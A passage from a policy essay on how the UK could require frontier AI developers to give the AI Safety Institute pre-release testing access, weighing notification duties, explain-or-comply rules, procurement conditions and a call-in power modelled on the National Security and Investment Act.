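Acting with other countries would also help with the American companies. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other governments. If a dozen countries accepted the same test, a developer would face one test instead of twelve and would risk losing a much larger market by refusing. The G20 is an obvious place to start, but it includes both the United States and China and works by consensus, so an agreement there is likely to be another set of voluntary commitments.

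### Can a test look like approval?

A test that finds nothing can make people more confident than they should be. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, approved the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer of breast implants. PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone. Thousands of women later sued TÜV. The company argued that its job had been to inspect the manufacturer's systems and not the implants, a distinction that most of the patients probably had not understood.

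When the British government set up AISI in 2023, it said that the institute's evaluations would not designate any system as "safe". That position is easier to maintain while AISI cannot block a release. Once a regulator can stop a release, people will reasonably assume that it had no serious objection to the models it lets through.

The regulator could limit the misunderstanding by publishing which version the testers had, how long they had it, and which risks they did not examine. Parliament could also specify in law that a test does not reduce the developer's liability. Companies could still mention the test in their marketing, but the alternative is to let them test their own products and advertise that, which is hardly less misleading.

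Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is that large companies favour rules that only they can afford. This has some force against requiring every developer to hold a licence, but less against a duty limited to the largest models, because any company that can pay for such a training run can afford a few weeks of testing. The threshold would need regular revision, since computation gets cheaper and a fixed number would eventually cover small firms.

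### Duties short of compulsory access

Parliament could begin with a duty to notify. A developer would have to tell the regulator when it had trained a model above a certain size, when a large part of its staff began using the model, and when it planned to release it. The duty would not give the regulator access, but AISI would know which models existed and could ask for access before release. Today AISI may not hear about a model until the company chooses to mention it. Developers would worry mainly about leaks, so few officials should see the notices.

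A duty to explain would put some added pressure on developers. British listed companies have to follow a corporate governance code or explain publicly why they haven't. Under a similar rule, a developer would have to give AISI access before release or publish its reasons for refusing. If the White House request was behind Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, this rule might have made the request public on 1 September. The public instead learned of it from a newspaper more than three weeks later.

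A company could meet such a duty with boilerplate, writing "security reasons" every time. The regulator would therefore need the right to ask for details in confidence and to say publicly if it found them unconvincing. The Commons science committee's 2024 proposal to name developers that refused access would be simpler, because the government could do it without a new law. However, naming a company without giving its reason might be unfair if it had paused outside tests because of a genuine security problem.

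The government could also refuse to buy any frontier model that AISI had not tested before release, which would need no new offence or fine. It would have to revise its memorandum with Google DeepMind, which rules out linking contracts to cooperation. The rule would also do little to persuade a developer with no interest in selling to the British state.

The most promising template for compulsory access may be the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021. It already requires anyone buying a large enough stake in a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, to notify the government and wait for approval. A deal completed without approval is void. Officials have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full review, and they clear most deals without one.

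A similar law for models would start with a notice from the developer and a short deadline, perhaps five working days. The regulator would let most models through and call in only those that seemed to be a real advance or raised a particular concern. AISI would then have a fixed period to test them. This would suit an institute with limited staff and put little burden on developers of ordinary updates. The regulator would have to rely on the developer's own notice to decide which models to call in, so the law would need a heavy penalty for false notices.

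Parliament could pass the call-in power now but leave it inactive. Ministers would activate it if, for example, developers refused AISI access to two frontier models within a year. Companies could keep the voluntary system for as long as they made it work. Ministers would have to tell Parliament about each refusal, which would mean giving up their policy of not commenting on which models AISI has received.
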